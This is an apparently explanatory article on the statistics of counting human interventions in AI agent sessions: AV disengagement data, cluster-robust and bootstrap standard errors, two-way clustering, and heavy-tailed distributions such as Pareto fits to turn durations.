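Newer studies of these reports mostly examine causes. Khan and colleagues sorted the written explanations into categories such as perception and planning, and *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) used machine learning to sort the 2023 reports in a similar way. The 8,216 reports for 2022 contain only 238 distinct explanations. Apart from the reanalysis by Pan and colleagues, no recent study appears to have measured how disengagement counts cluster by car or month.

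*Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Min, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for deciding how much testing a self-driving car needs. The method assumes that disengagements follow a Poisson process. If the dispersion were instead 2, as it was for Waymo, a test would need about twice the planned mileage to achieve the same precision.

The most recent annual reports cover more than 9 million miles driven from December 2024 to November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The department also says there that it did not design the reports for comparing companies. Comparing one company's results across years is also difficult. Nuro's cars averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. Worse software, harder routes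 or more cautious drivers could explain the drop.

The California DMV adopted rules in April 2026 that end this series. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking among the new safety measures. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency explains that it dropped disengagement reports because they included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. A takeover will still count if the driver is responding to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably.

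### From test cars to software agents

Coding and web agents also run shared software, so a developer who compares only users could miss the effect of a faulty release, just as the comparison of cars missed the variation between months. Comparing the number of interventions per turn or per hour across releases or weeks would reveal the effect.

Users of a coding agent could still differ a lot from one another, even though the cars differ little. Cars in a fleet are built to behave alike, and the state's reports identify the car but not the driver. If drivers rotated between cars, a cautious driver's extra takeovers would be spread across the fleet. A coding agent's user is more like the driver than the car, and often chooses the task as well.

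Test drivers are also a more uniform group than the public. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Test Drivers*, they must be employees, contractors or designees of the company, be trained in the system's capabilities and limitations, and actively monitor the car. Many agent users have no such training and may look away for long stretches. Personal judgement matters even among trained drivers, who initiated 89% of disengagements in the 2022 reports and 84% in the 2023 reports. Khan and colleagues found that many of these were precautionary, because companies had told drivers to take over whenever in doubt.

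Another difference is that companies wrote the disengagement reports themselves and included only the events they judged reportable, whereas an agent's log can record every interruption automatically.

According to Pan and colleagues, nobody has yet published a long-term field log for AI agents comparable to the California data. They want such logs to link each failure to the amount of activity, measured in task-hours or tool calls, and to the versions of the model, tools and permissions in use. If the logs also included a pseudonym for each user, researchers could test for differences between users and between releases in the same data.

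## Correlated sessions and cluster-robust standard errors

The test cars within a fleet showed little sign of differing from one another, but the twenty users in the invented record differ a great deal. Ten sessions with one user therefore provide less information about users in general than ten sessions with ten different users, so the error bar on the average rate should be wider than it would be if the sessions were independent.

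### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. With users as the clusters:

ρ = variance between users / (variance between users + variance within users)

It also equals the correlation between two sessions picked at random from the same user. In the invented record, the variance between users' rates is 2.92 and the variance within users averages 1.00, so ρ is 2.92/3.92, or 0.74.

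To see what this does to an error bar, add up m sessions from one user, each with variance σ². The variance of the total includes the m separate variances, plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different sessions:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the sessions were independent, the variance would be only mσ². The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. With ten sessions per user, it is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or about 7.7. The 200 sessions therefore carry about as much information as 26 independent ones. Treating all 200 as independent gave a standard error of 0.14, and multiplying that by √7.7 raises it to 0.39.

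The next table shows how the standard error would change with different numbers of users and sessions, if users kept the same mix of rates.

| Users | Sessions per user | Standard error of the mean rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.14 |

Recording a hundred times as many sessions from the same twenty people hardly narrows the error bar, because most of the uncertainty comes from which people are in the sample. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports a similar limit for tests in which language models attempt each programming problem several times. Repetition could narrow the confidence intervals by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. With unlimited runs, only the variance between problems remains, so an interval shrinks to √ρ times its single-run width. If the 14% reduction is relative to a single run, ρ is 0.86²,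 or 0.74, the same as in the invented record.

Agent tests show the same kind of correlation when an agent repeats a task. In a pilot, *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, found a ρ of 0.48 between trials of the same task. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), agents attempted 15 tasks five times each, and intervals that ignored the grouping were typically about 1.5 times too narrow. That corresponds to a design effect of 2.25 and a ρ of about 0.3.

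A low ρ can still produce a large design effect if each user has many sessions. When counts follow a Poisson distribution around each user's own rate, ρ = αμ/(1 + αμ), where μ is the mean count per session. In the earlier example of rare interventions, μ is 0.05 and α is 3, so ρ is 0.13, but the design effect with 100 sessions per user is 14.

### The cluster-robust standard error of a mean

The design effect formula applies to clusters of equal size that share a single ρ. A cluster-robust standard error needs neither condition. It allows any pattern of correlation among one user's sessions and assumes only that different users are independent. For the mean of n sessions, the version that Miller recommends for language-model tests amounts to:

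SE² = [Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² + Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)] / n²

Here sᵢ is the number of interventions in session i and s̄ is the overall mean.

- **The first sum** runs over all sessions. On its own, it gives the ordinary standard error for independent sessions.
- **The second sum** runs over all pairs of different sessions from the same user, counting each pair in both orders. A product is positive when both sessions are above the mean or both are below it. If a user's sessions are unrelated, the positive and negative products roughly cancel.

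In the invented record, the first sum is about 784 and the second about 5,052, so pairs of sessions account for 87% of the variance. The developer doesn't need to calculate every product, because each user's contributions to the two sums add up to the square of that user's total deviation from the mean. The developer already has the sum of these squares, 5,836, from calculating the index of dispersion.

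One small correction remains. The deviations are measured from the sample's own mean, which makes them slightly too small, so analysts multiply the sum by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters:

SE = √(20/19 × 5,836) / 200 = 0.39

The usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small for the 95% interval because the standard error is estimated from only twenty totals. The t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of users, accounts for this. Its multiplier is 2.09, which gives an interval from 0.18 to 1.82.

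When all users have equal exposure, this calculation has a simple link to the index of dispersion. Write s² for the variance of the user totals and ȳ for their mean:

- clustered variance of the rate = G × s² / n²
- Poisson variance of the rate = G × ȳ / n²

The ratio of the clustered variance to the Poisson variance is s²/ȳ, the index of dispersion of user totals. Here it is 30.7, so the clustered standard error is √30.7, or 5.5, times the Poisson one. The ratio reflects both problems, since the variance of single sessions is about 3.9 times the Poisson value and the correlation between sessions multiplies it by another 7.7. That the ratio equals the index of dispersion also explains why the quasi-Poisson correction gave 0.39 when applied to user totals.

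### Few users and dominant users

The interval from 0.18 to 1.82 is reliable only if the mean of the user totals is close to normally distributed and the sample gives a good estimate of their variance. Neither condition holds here, because two of the twenty users account for 86% of the squared deviations.

A large population with the same mix as the record would have 10% heavy users and a true rate of 1.00. About 12% of random samples of twenty users (0.9²⁰) would contain no heavy users. The mean in such a sample would be around 0.44, and the interval would typically end near 0.65, below the true rate. A nominal 95% interval would therefore contain the true rate at most about 88% of the time, and a developer whose sample had no heavy users could not tell from the data that the interval had missed.

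Unequal exposure causes a different problem. Suppose one of the heavy users had 100 sessions instead of ten, still with six interventions in each. There would then be 740 interventions in 290 sessions, or 2.55 per session, and that user would account for 34% of the sessions. The usual formula gives a standard error of 1.27. But the mean would be only 0.74 without this user. Their sessions pull it towards their own rate of six, which makes their deviation from it look smaller than it should.

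The jackknife avoids this by leaving out each cluster in turn and measuring how much the estimate moves:

SE² = (G − 1)/G × Σ (estimate without cluster g − full estimate)²

The jackknife gives a standard error of 1.80, which is 42% larger. In the original record, where every user has ten sessions, the jackknife and the usual formula both give 0.39. Leaving out either heavy user in that record lowers the mean from 1.00 to 0.74, while leaving out any other user changes it by less than 5%.

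MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain in *Cluster-Robust Inference* why one huge cluster is a problem. The theory behind these standard errors assumes that the number of clusters grows, and it fails if one cluster keeps a fixed share of the sample as that happens. They add that very uneven cluster sizes cause more trouble when the data are heavy-tailed.

The number of clusters needed depends on how similar they are. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite about 50 as the standard minimum in *GYROval*, a test of cultural values in language models. They put the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% when there are 11 to 20 clusters. By the 50-cluster standard, the invented record would have too few users even if none of them were dominant.

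### Corrections for small numbers of clusters

The t distribution is the easiest correction, but it is incomplete. It is exact if users' averages are normally distributed and exposure is equal. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a proof that covers other distributions when clusters are few but large. That proof requires the correlation within a cluster to fade quickly, so it does not apply when each user has a lasting rate of their own.

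A second approach reduces the bias in the standard error. Pesaran and Xie (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections*, show that the relative bias of the common formulas shrinks in proportion to 1/G in regressions with a continuous predictor. The bias of their corrected version shrinks in proportion to 1/G². When a regression compares two groups of clusters, however, the smaller group limits the accuracy. If only two teams have tried a new agent, adding more teams that haven't tried it helps little. With so few clusters in one group, the corrected variance can even be negative.

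For a plain mean with equal exposure, the factor of 20/19 removes the bias, so a more elaborate correction makes no difference. The problem in the invented record is the skewed distribution of users.

The cluster bootstrap calculates an interval by resampling users, without assuming a bell curve. The developer draws twenty users at random from the twenty in the record, with replacement, and keeps all the sessions of each user drawn. Some users will appear more than once and others not at all. The developer calculates the mean rate, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of the interval. *ClawsBench* resamples tasks instead of users, averaging each task's repeats and then resampling those averages 10,000 times.

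For the invented record, the cluster bootstrap gives an interval from 0.37 to 1.84. The interval extends further above the mean than below it, which suits counts with a few large values. But the bootstrap resamples only the users in the sample, so it can't account for types of user that the sample missed.

The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every user and changes the signs of their deviations:

1. Choose a possible true rate, such as 0.5, and calculate how far each user's total is from the total it implies.
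2. For each user, flip a coin to decide whether to reverse the sign of the deviation. All of a user's sessions change sign together.
3. Calculate the t-statistic for the simulated record, and repeat thousands of times.
4. Reject the chosen rate if the real t-statistic is more extreme than 95% of the simulated ones. The interval consists of all the rates that survive.

The method accounts for how much the result depends on two people, because the two largest deviations stay in every simulated record. It gives an interval from about 0.3 to 1.8. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend running it routinely, at least to check that it agrees with the ordinary method.

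The wild cluster bootstrap flips signs at random, which treats a user who is 50 interventions above the mean as if they could equally well be 50 below it. That is impossible when the mean is 10. With five clusters there are only 2⁵, or 32, sign patterns, so Pesaran and Xie cite advice to draw from six possible multipliers instead of two when there are 12 clusters or fewer. For samples with one or a few very large clusters, *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) proposes versions that build on the jackknife. In Pesaran and Xie's simulations, no method was best in every case.

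| Method | 95% interval for the mean rate |
|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.86 to 1.14 |
| Quasi-Poisson, sessions treated as independent | 0.73 to 1.27 |
| Cluster-robust, multiplier of 1.96 | 0.23 to 1.77 |
| Cluster-robust, t with 19 degrees of freedom | 0.18 to 1.82 |
| Cluster bootstrap | 0.37 to 1.84 |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | about 0.3 to 1.8 |

The last four intervals differ mainly at the lower end. All four are several times wider than the Poisson interval, so clustering by user matters far more here than the choice among clustered methods.

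### When to cluster, and by what

Econometricians have often advised clustering wherever observations in a group may be correlated, using the broadest groups the data allow. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017; journal version 2023), Abadie, Athey and colleagues argue that the decision should depend on how the data were sampled and how treatment was assigned, rather than on correlation. They advise against clustering if researchers neither sampled whole clusters from a larger population of clusters nor assigned a treatment to whole clusters, even if clustering would change the standard error.

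"When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?" shows that clustered standard errors can be much too large, using a simulated population of 10 million people in 100 equal clusters. A treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowers it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect is zero. Each person has an even chance of treatment, independently of everyone else, and each sample is a random 1% of the population. In one such sample, the ordinary standard error was 0.004 and the clustered one was 0.100. Over 10,000 repetitions, confidence intervals based on the ordinary standard error had accurate coverage, while those based on the clustered one were much too wide. Every sample includes all 100 clusters, so differences between clusters don't make the estimate vary from one sample to the next.

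The same reasoning gives three different error bars for the invented record:

- **These twenty users only:** if an agent is an internal tool with twenty users and their rates are steady, the record includes every cluster. The standard error is 0.07.
- **A company with forty users:** if the twenty are a random half of the workforce, the uncertainty concerns only the other half. The standard error is about 0.28.
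- **Customers in general:** if the twenty are a tiny fraction of all users, the standard error is 0.39.

The usual clustered formula corresponds to the last case. Abadie and colleagues point out that it implicitly assumes the sampled clusters are a small fraction of the clusters in the population of interest.

MacKinnon and colleagues take the more traditional view that the data are one of many possible outcomes of a random process. This view can justify clustering even when the record includes everyone. One of the twenty staff might start a difficult project next month and intervene more often in all ten of their sessions. A forecast for the same twenty people would need to allow for such shifts, so the standard error of 0.07 would be too small. But when a developer samples some users to learn about future customers, both views lead to clustering by user.

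The choice of cluster also matters when users belong to teams. Colleagues may share a codebase, instructions for the agent and habits of supervision, so their sessions may be correlated. In SWE-chat, about 16% of sessions came from one company's repository, and treating its contributors as independent could make an error bar too narrow. MacKinnon and colleagues cite simulations in which clusters that were too narrow led to many false positives, and the problem grew as the clusters got larger. Clusters that were too broad also caused some false positives and made real effects harder to detect, especially when there were few of them. One of their rules of thumb is to cluster at whichever level gives the largest standard error, though this is sometimes too cautious.

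They also describe a check that uses a meaningless variable. A developer could randomly label ten of the twenty users "A" and the rest "B", test whether the two groups' intervention rates differ, and repeat this with many random labellings. A valid test at the 5% level should give a significant result about 5% of the time. In the invented record, a test with Poisson standard errors gives one 54% of the time, mostly because both heavy users often land in the same group. A test that compares user averages gives one less than 2% of the time, so it is conservative.

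### Users and tasks that cross

Tasks can be clusters as well. If everyone finds the same database migration difficult, sessions on that task will resemble one another whoever the user is. Users are not nested inside tasks in the way that colleagues are nested inside a team, because each user does several tasks and each task has several users. Two-way clustering allows correlation between any two sessions that share either a user or a task:

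two-way variance = variance clustered by user + variance clustered by task − variance clustered by user and task together

The last term treats each combination of a user and a task as a separate cluster. Subtracting it prevents double counting, because sessions that share both a user and a task are counted in both of the first two terms.

Suppose everyone in the invented record did the same ten tasks, one per session. Two hard tasks drew 60 interventions each and the other eight drew 10 each, and every user's rate rose and fell with the difficulty of the task. The variance is then:

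0.1536 + 0.1111 − 0.0394 = 0.2253

The standard error is the square root of this, 0.47, and applies to an average over new users doing new tasks. Clustering by user alone gives 0.39, which is suitable for new users doing the same ten tasks. Clustering by task alone gives 0.33, which is suitable for the same users doing new tasks. Clustering by combination of user and task would give 0.20, because each combination here is a single session, so the calculation ignores both kinds of correlation.

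With ten tasks, two of which dominate, the problems of few and unequal clusters return. The subtraction can also produce a negative variance. MacKinnon and colleagues note that dropping the subtracted term avoids this and is valid in large samples under some assumptions, but the theory of two-way clustering is still developing.

Two-way clustering puts an error bar on the average without showing how much of the variation comes from users and how much from tasks. A model with crossed random effects estimates both:

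log(expected interventions) = b₀ + uᵢ + vⱼ

Here uᵢ is the effect of user i and vⱼ is the effect of task j. The model assumes that each set of effects is normally distributed with mean zero, and it estimates the two standard deviations.

Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues (2026), in *It's Complicated*, used models of this kind in an online programming course, treating exercises as tasks. After an incorrect first attempt, whether a student's next submission was correct varied more between exercises than between students, with standard deviations of 1.03 and 0.47 on the model's log-odds scale. Whether a student ever solved the exercise varied more between students, with a standard deviation of 3.77 against 1.41 between exercises. A developer might find a similar split, where how often people step in depends mostly on how hard the task is, and whether they eventually give up on the agent depends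 mostly on the person.

The intercept of a random-effects model also doesn't give the overall mean. In the equation above, e^(b₀) is the expected count for a user and a task in the middle of their distributions, and a few heavy users barely affect it. If users' effects have a standard deviation of 1 and tasks don't differ, the mean rate over all users is e^(1/2), or about 1.65, times e^(b₀). A developer who quotes e^(b₀) as the average would therefore understate the total number of interventions.

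### The debate over error bars in AI evaluation

Researchers who test language models have argued over the same methods, applied to test questions instead of sessions. Miller compared clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The last column of the table gives the ρ that each ratio of the two standard errors would imply if all clusters in a test were the same size.

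| Test | Cluster | Questions per cluster | Clustered error ÷ naive error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Reading passage | 16 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | One maths problem in several languages | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | Reading passage | 3 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

These tests have between 250 and 1,045 clusters, enough for the usual theory to work well unless a few clusters are very large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many newer tests are far smaller. Under the CLT (central limit theorem), averages of large samples are approximately normal.

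Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy and, for each, simulated 200 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. In the clustered version, each group of questions had its own accuracy, which varied around the overall one. They counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. In small samples, both the naive and the clustered CLT intervals contained it less often than they should. Only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each cluster had the right coverage at every sample size. The paper plots these results as curves, and the only shortfall it quantifies is for independent questions, where nominal 95% CLT intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions.

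Their Bayesian model draws each cluster's accuracy on right-or-wrong answers from a beta distribution, just as the negative binomial model for counts draws each user's intervention rate from a gamma distribution. The analysis starts with a prior distribution for the overall accuracy and for how much clusters differ, then gives more weight to values that make the observed results more probable. A developer could apply the model directly to the share of sessions with at least one intervention.

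The simulation favours the Bayesian model in one respect, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the data from the model's own priors. Coverage was still nearly ideal when they used other distributions for the overall accuracy. But when they fixed the overall accuracy, they still drew the amount of clustering from the model's prior, which implies strong clustering, with an average ρ of about 0.6. Real users also may not follow a smooth curve. A gamma distribution fits the invented record badly, and a Bayesian model that assumed a gamma distribution would too.

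The comparison also omits the wild cluster bootstrap and the jackknife, which are among the strongest alternatives. Bowyer and colleagues write that they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method designed for such data. Their results are good evidence against using a multiplier of 1.96 with only a few clusters, but they don't show that only a Bayesian model can do better.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a random-effects model and Miller's formula agree when every cluster has the same internal correlation. If the correlation differs between clusters, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance, while the random-effects model uses a single pooled value. Correlations may well differ in intervention logs, with some users consistent from session to session and others erratic. In simulations with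 250 clusters, clustered standard errors averaged 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive ones, depending on correlation strength and cluster size.

Mandujano Reyes also found two practical problems with random-effects models. When clustering was weak, the software sometimes estimated the variation between clusters as zero, which would hide the clustering entirely. In a comparison of six models on 1,497 shared questions, a random-effects model with effects for subjects but not for individual questions gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two models. Adding question effects reduced it to 0.0130, because the same questions tended to be hard for different models.

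*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library with a function that resamples whole clusters. A developer could use it on an intervention log by entering users as the clusters. The library's tests check bootstrap coverage over 200 simulated datasets. That is too few to detect moderate errors, because the measured coverage would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points if the true coverage were 95%.

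Evidence for the cluster bootstrap with few clusters therefore has to come from other studies. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses a cluster bootstrap to decide which agent evaluations an automated judge can take over from people. The method's guarantee is asymptotic in the number of tasks, but simulations supported it with as few as 20. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* had only 15 tasks, so it describes its intervals as approximate and as applying to that set of tasks. In its regressions, every effect that was significant under the normal distribution remained significant under a t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom.

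## Heavy-tailed distributions

The standard errors and bootstrap intervals for the invented record assume that the counts have a finite variance, so that no single user affects the results much once the sample is large. In a heavy-tailed distribution, one observation can outweigh thousands of others, and the variance may be infinite. The record has only two heavy users, which is too few to rule out such a distribution.

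### Long tails and heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In symbols, for every positive number t, however small:

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x increases

The negative binomial model fails this test, however overdispersed it is. Writing k for 1/α, the probability of y + 1 interventions divided by the probability of y is:

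P(y + 1) / P(y) = [(y + k) / (y + 1)] × [αμ / (1 + αμ)]

The first factor approaches 1 as y grows, so each further intervention multiplies the probability by almost the same number. For the invented record, with a mean of 10 and an α of 2.97, that number is 0.967. The tail is long but falls geometrically, so the mean, variance and averages of all higher powers are finite.

The standard example of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who studied the distribution of wealth in the late 19th century. For any x above a minimum m:

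P(X > x) = (m/x)^β

A tail of this form is a power law, and the exponent β is its tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. Doubling x always divides the probability by 2^β, whereas under an exponential curve the factor grows as x increases.

The next table compares two distributions of interventions per user, both with a mean of 10.

| Distribution | 70 or more interventions | 700 or more interventions |
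|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial, α = 2.97 | 1.8% | 4 in a trillion |
| Pareto, β = 1.5 | 1.0% | 1 in 3,000 |

The negative binomial predicts more users with 70 interventions than the Pareto does, but almost none with 700. A sample of twenty users would rarely show the difference.

The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal curve, lies between the two. Its tail is heavy by the definition above, but its variance and higher moments are all finite.

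### Minutes spent per intervention

Suppose the time a person spends on each intervention follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of one minute and an index of 1.5. The probability density is 1.5 × x^(−2.5), and the mean is:

∫₁^∞ x × 1.5x^(−2.5) dx = 3 minutes

The variance requires the average of x². Up to a limit L, this integral is:

∫₁^L x² × 1.5x^(−2.5) dx = 3(√L − 1)

It grows without limit as L increases, so the variance is infinite. A Pareto distribution has a finite mean only if its index is above 1 and a finite variance only if its index is above 2.

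Half of the interventions take less than 1.6 minutes, and 81% are shorter than the mean. The longest fraction q of interventions takes up q^(1 − 1/β) of the total time, which is the cube root of q when β is 1.5. The longest 10% therefore take up 46% of the time, and the longest 1% take up 22%.

A few long interventions also make the average hard to estimate. Among n interventions, the expected number that last more than x minutes is n × x^(−1.5). This equals 1 when x is n^(2/3), so the longest of the n usually lasts about that long. Dividing by n shows how much it adds to the average:

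n^(2/3) / n = n^(−1/3)

With 1,000 interventions, the longest typically lasts about 100 minutes and adds 0.1 minutes to the average. With 8,000, the longest lasts about 400 minutes and adds 0.05 minutes. The error of the average shrinks at the same rate, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times when the variance is finite.

In about two-thirds of large samples, the average falls below the true mean of 3 minutes because the sample has too few very long interventions. In the remaining third, it is too high, sometimes by a lot. A sample of 1,000 interventions has about a 3% chance of including one longer than 1,000 minutes, which would add at least a minute to the average. The sample standard deviation tends to rise as the sample grows, and the usual confidence intervals and the ordinary bootstrap are unreliable.

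If no intervention lasts longer than eight hours, the variance of the durations is finite and the central limit theorem eventually applies. But only one intervention in 10,500 would reach that limit, so a sample needs to be much larger than 10,000 before the limit makes its average approximately normally distributed.

### Where heavy tails are plausible

A user can stop a turn only once, so a session can't have more interruptions than turns. This limit is often low; in the coding-agent records that *TraceLab* released, half of the sessions had only one request. But if session lengths are heavy-tailed and users interrupt a steady share of turns, interruptions per session will have the same tail index as session length.

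Session length, cost and the time needed to repair a mistake have no such tight limit. The next table gives figures from *TraceLab*, with costs estimated from list prices. Every session in the top 1% is at or above the 99th percentile, so that percentile can be used to calculate a minimum for the group's share of the total.

| Per session | Median | Mean | 99th percentile | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
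| Requests | 1 | 9.2 | 137 | at least 15% |
| Cost | $0.61 | $9.70 | $178 | at least 18% |
| Elapsed time | 5.1 minutes | 8.2 hours | 206.5 hours | at least 25% |

The time agents spend running tools such as tests and searches is even more concentrated. According to the project's website, SyFI TraceLab, tool calls longer than a minute make up 3.4% of calls but 83.6% of total tool time.

A concentration of interventions among a few users doesn't alone prove that the distribution has a heavy tail. In the invented record, two of the twenty users account for 60% of the interventions, but a light-tailed distribution could produce the same share. The *TraceLab* sessions come from only 43 developers, so a few people's habits may influence the most extreme values.

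### Hard tasks and repeated attempts

Tasks that an agent almost never solves are another possible source of heavy tails. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it still hasn't succeeded after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. The average over many tasks can fall much more slowly. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is then:

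∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1)

Half the tasks need only one attempt, but 10% remain unsolved after nine and 1% after 99. The average number of attempts needed is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove a general version of this result. If the density of p near zero is approximately C × p^(β − 1), only the hardest tasks matter after many attempts, and (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation that substitutes z = kp:

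share unsolved ≈ ∫ e^(−kp) × C × p^(β − 1) dp = C × Γ(β) × k^(−β)

The number of attempts needed therefore has a power-law tail with index β. An earlier paper, *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), reached a similar result by assuming that difficulty follows a beta distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies this pattern of difficulty.

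They checked the explanation on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, using Pythia language models. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average across problems followed a power law. Single-attempt success rates also had the predicted excess of values near zero.

The repeated-attempts model and the negative binomial both give each unit its own rate, but they produce high counts differently. In the negative binomial, very high counts come from users with very high rates, and the gamma distribution makes such users exponentially rare. With repeated attempts, high counts come from success probabilities near zero, which need not be rare. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) includes a theorem showing that if the density of the success probability p falls fast enough near zero, the share of unsolved tasks falls faster than any power law.

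It is uncertain how far these results extend to everyday work. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may show power laws because their designers deliberately include a spread of difficulty, and because researchers pay more attention to striking patterns. When an agent fails every available attempt at a task, its exact success rate on that task is unknown, so the shape of the distribution closest to zero depends on a fitted curve. People supervising an agent can also give up, or make corrections that may raise the chance that the next attempt works, rather than simply letting it retry.

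### What turn durations show

Turn durations are the closest published evidence on heavy tails in agent use. Anthropic reports that the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. The 99.9th percentile then declined somewhat as the user base doubled, possibly because the mix of users and projects had changed.

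A median turn length of 45 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes fit a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5 and a lognormal distribution equally well, because each distribution has two adjustable parameters and can match any two quantiles exactly. The distributions differ for rarer turns, and the longest turn in a million would last about 7 hours under the lognormal and 71 hours under the Pareto.

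In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code turns had a median duration of about 20 seconds, a 90th percentile under a minute and a half, and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. *TraceLab* also gives three quantiles, for the time an agent takes to complete a request. As a rough check, the table uses two quantiles from each source to predict the third.

| Records | Quantiles used | Quantile predicted | Lognormal | Pareto | Observed |
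|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Median and 99.9th | 90th | 2.8 minutes | 1.3 minutes | under 1.5 minutes |
| *TraceLab* | Median and 90th | 99th | 42 minutes | 173 minutes | 44 minutes |

The Pareto fits SWE-chat better than the lognormal does, but the lognormal fits TraceLab much better. Even in SWE-chat, the Pareto doesn't convincingly describe all turns, because the fitted curve has a minimum of 11 seconds and some turns are surely shorter. It also implies an average of about one minute, whereas Baumann and colleagues report averages of 6.3 minutes for turns that write code and 3.5 minutes for turns that explain or test it. Their averages may include agents other than Claude Code.

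A power law could still describe the longest turns, since real data rarely follow one over their whole range. An analyst needs the individual turn durations to test this.

### Fitting and testing a power law

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out a method with four steps:

1. Choose the threshold above which the power law starts. For each candidate, fit a power law to the data above it and find the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. Keep the threshold with the smallest such gap.
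2. Estimate the tail index from the n observations above the threshold, x_min.
3. Test the fit. Simulate many datasets from the fitted model, repeat the whole fitting procedure on each, and calculate how often the gap is larger than in the real data. If this happens in 10% of simulations or fewer, reject the power law.
4. Compare the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal, using a likelihood-ratio test that can also find the data insufficient to choose.

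The estimate in the second step is:

β = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min)

Under a power law, the logarithm of xᵢ/x_min follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/β, so the index is one divided by the average logarithm. The standard error is about β/√n. (Clauset and colleagues report the exponent of the density, which is β + 1.)

With 100 interventions longer than one minute and an estimated index of 1.5, the standard error is 0.15 and the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 1.8. The mean of a Pareto distribution with index β and a one-minute minimum is β/(β − 1) minutes, so even if the power law is correct, 100 observations only narrow the mean to between about 2.3 and 5.9 minutes.

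Counts need a different formula from durations. Clauset and colleagues simulated 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with an index of 1.5 and a minimum of 1. The formula for continuous data gave an index of 3.46, which would wrongly imply a finite variance. The formula for whole numbers gave 1.49. When x_min is about 6 or more, subtracting 0.5 from it in the continuous formula makes that formula accurate to about 1% for counts.

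The method also needs a lot of data. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 observations to estimate the index, and in a difficult test case they needed about 1,000 above the threshold to locate the threshold well. With 100 observations, their goodness-of-fit test could not reliably reject a power law when the data were lognormal or exponential. The test also treats observations as independent, so it overestimates the evidence provided by turns from the same user.

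They applied the method to 24 datasets that people had suspected of following power laws, including city populations, wars and earthquakes. The test rejected the power law for seven of them. Among the other 17, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick* was the only one with no plausible alternative. The lognormal remained possible for every dataset except the sizes of files sent over the web.

### Why log-log plots mislead

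Many analysts look for a power law by plotting a histogram with logarithmic scales on both axes. Taking logarithms of a power-law density gives a straight line:

log p(x) = constant − (β + 1) × log x

A nearly straight line on log-log axes doesn't prove that the data follow a power law. A lognormal density is a parabola on these axes, and a short stretch of a wide parabola looks straight. Clauset and colleagues plotted the cumulative distributions of 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three looked roughly straight. A high r², the share of variation that the fitted line explains, is no better evidence of a power law.

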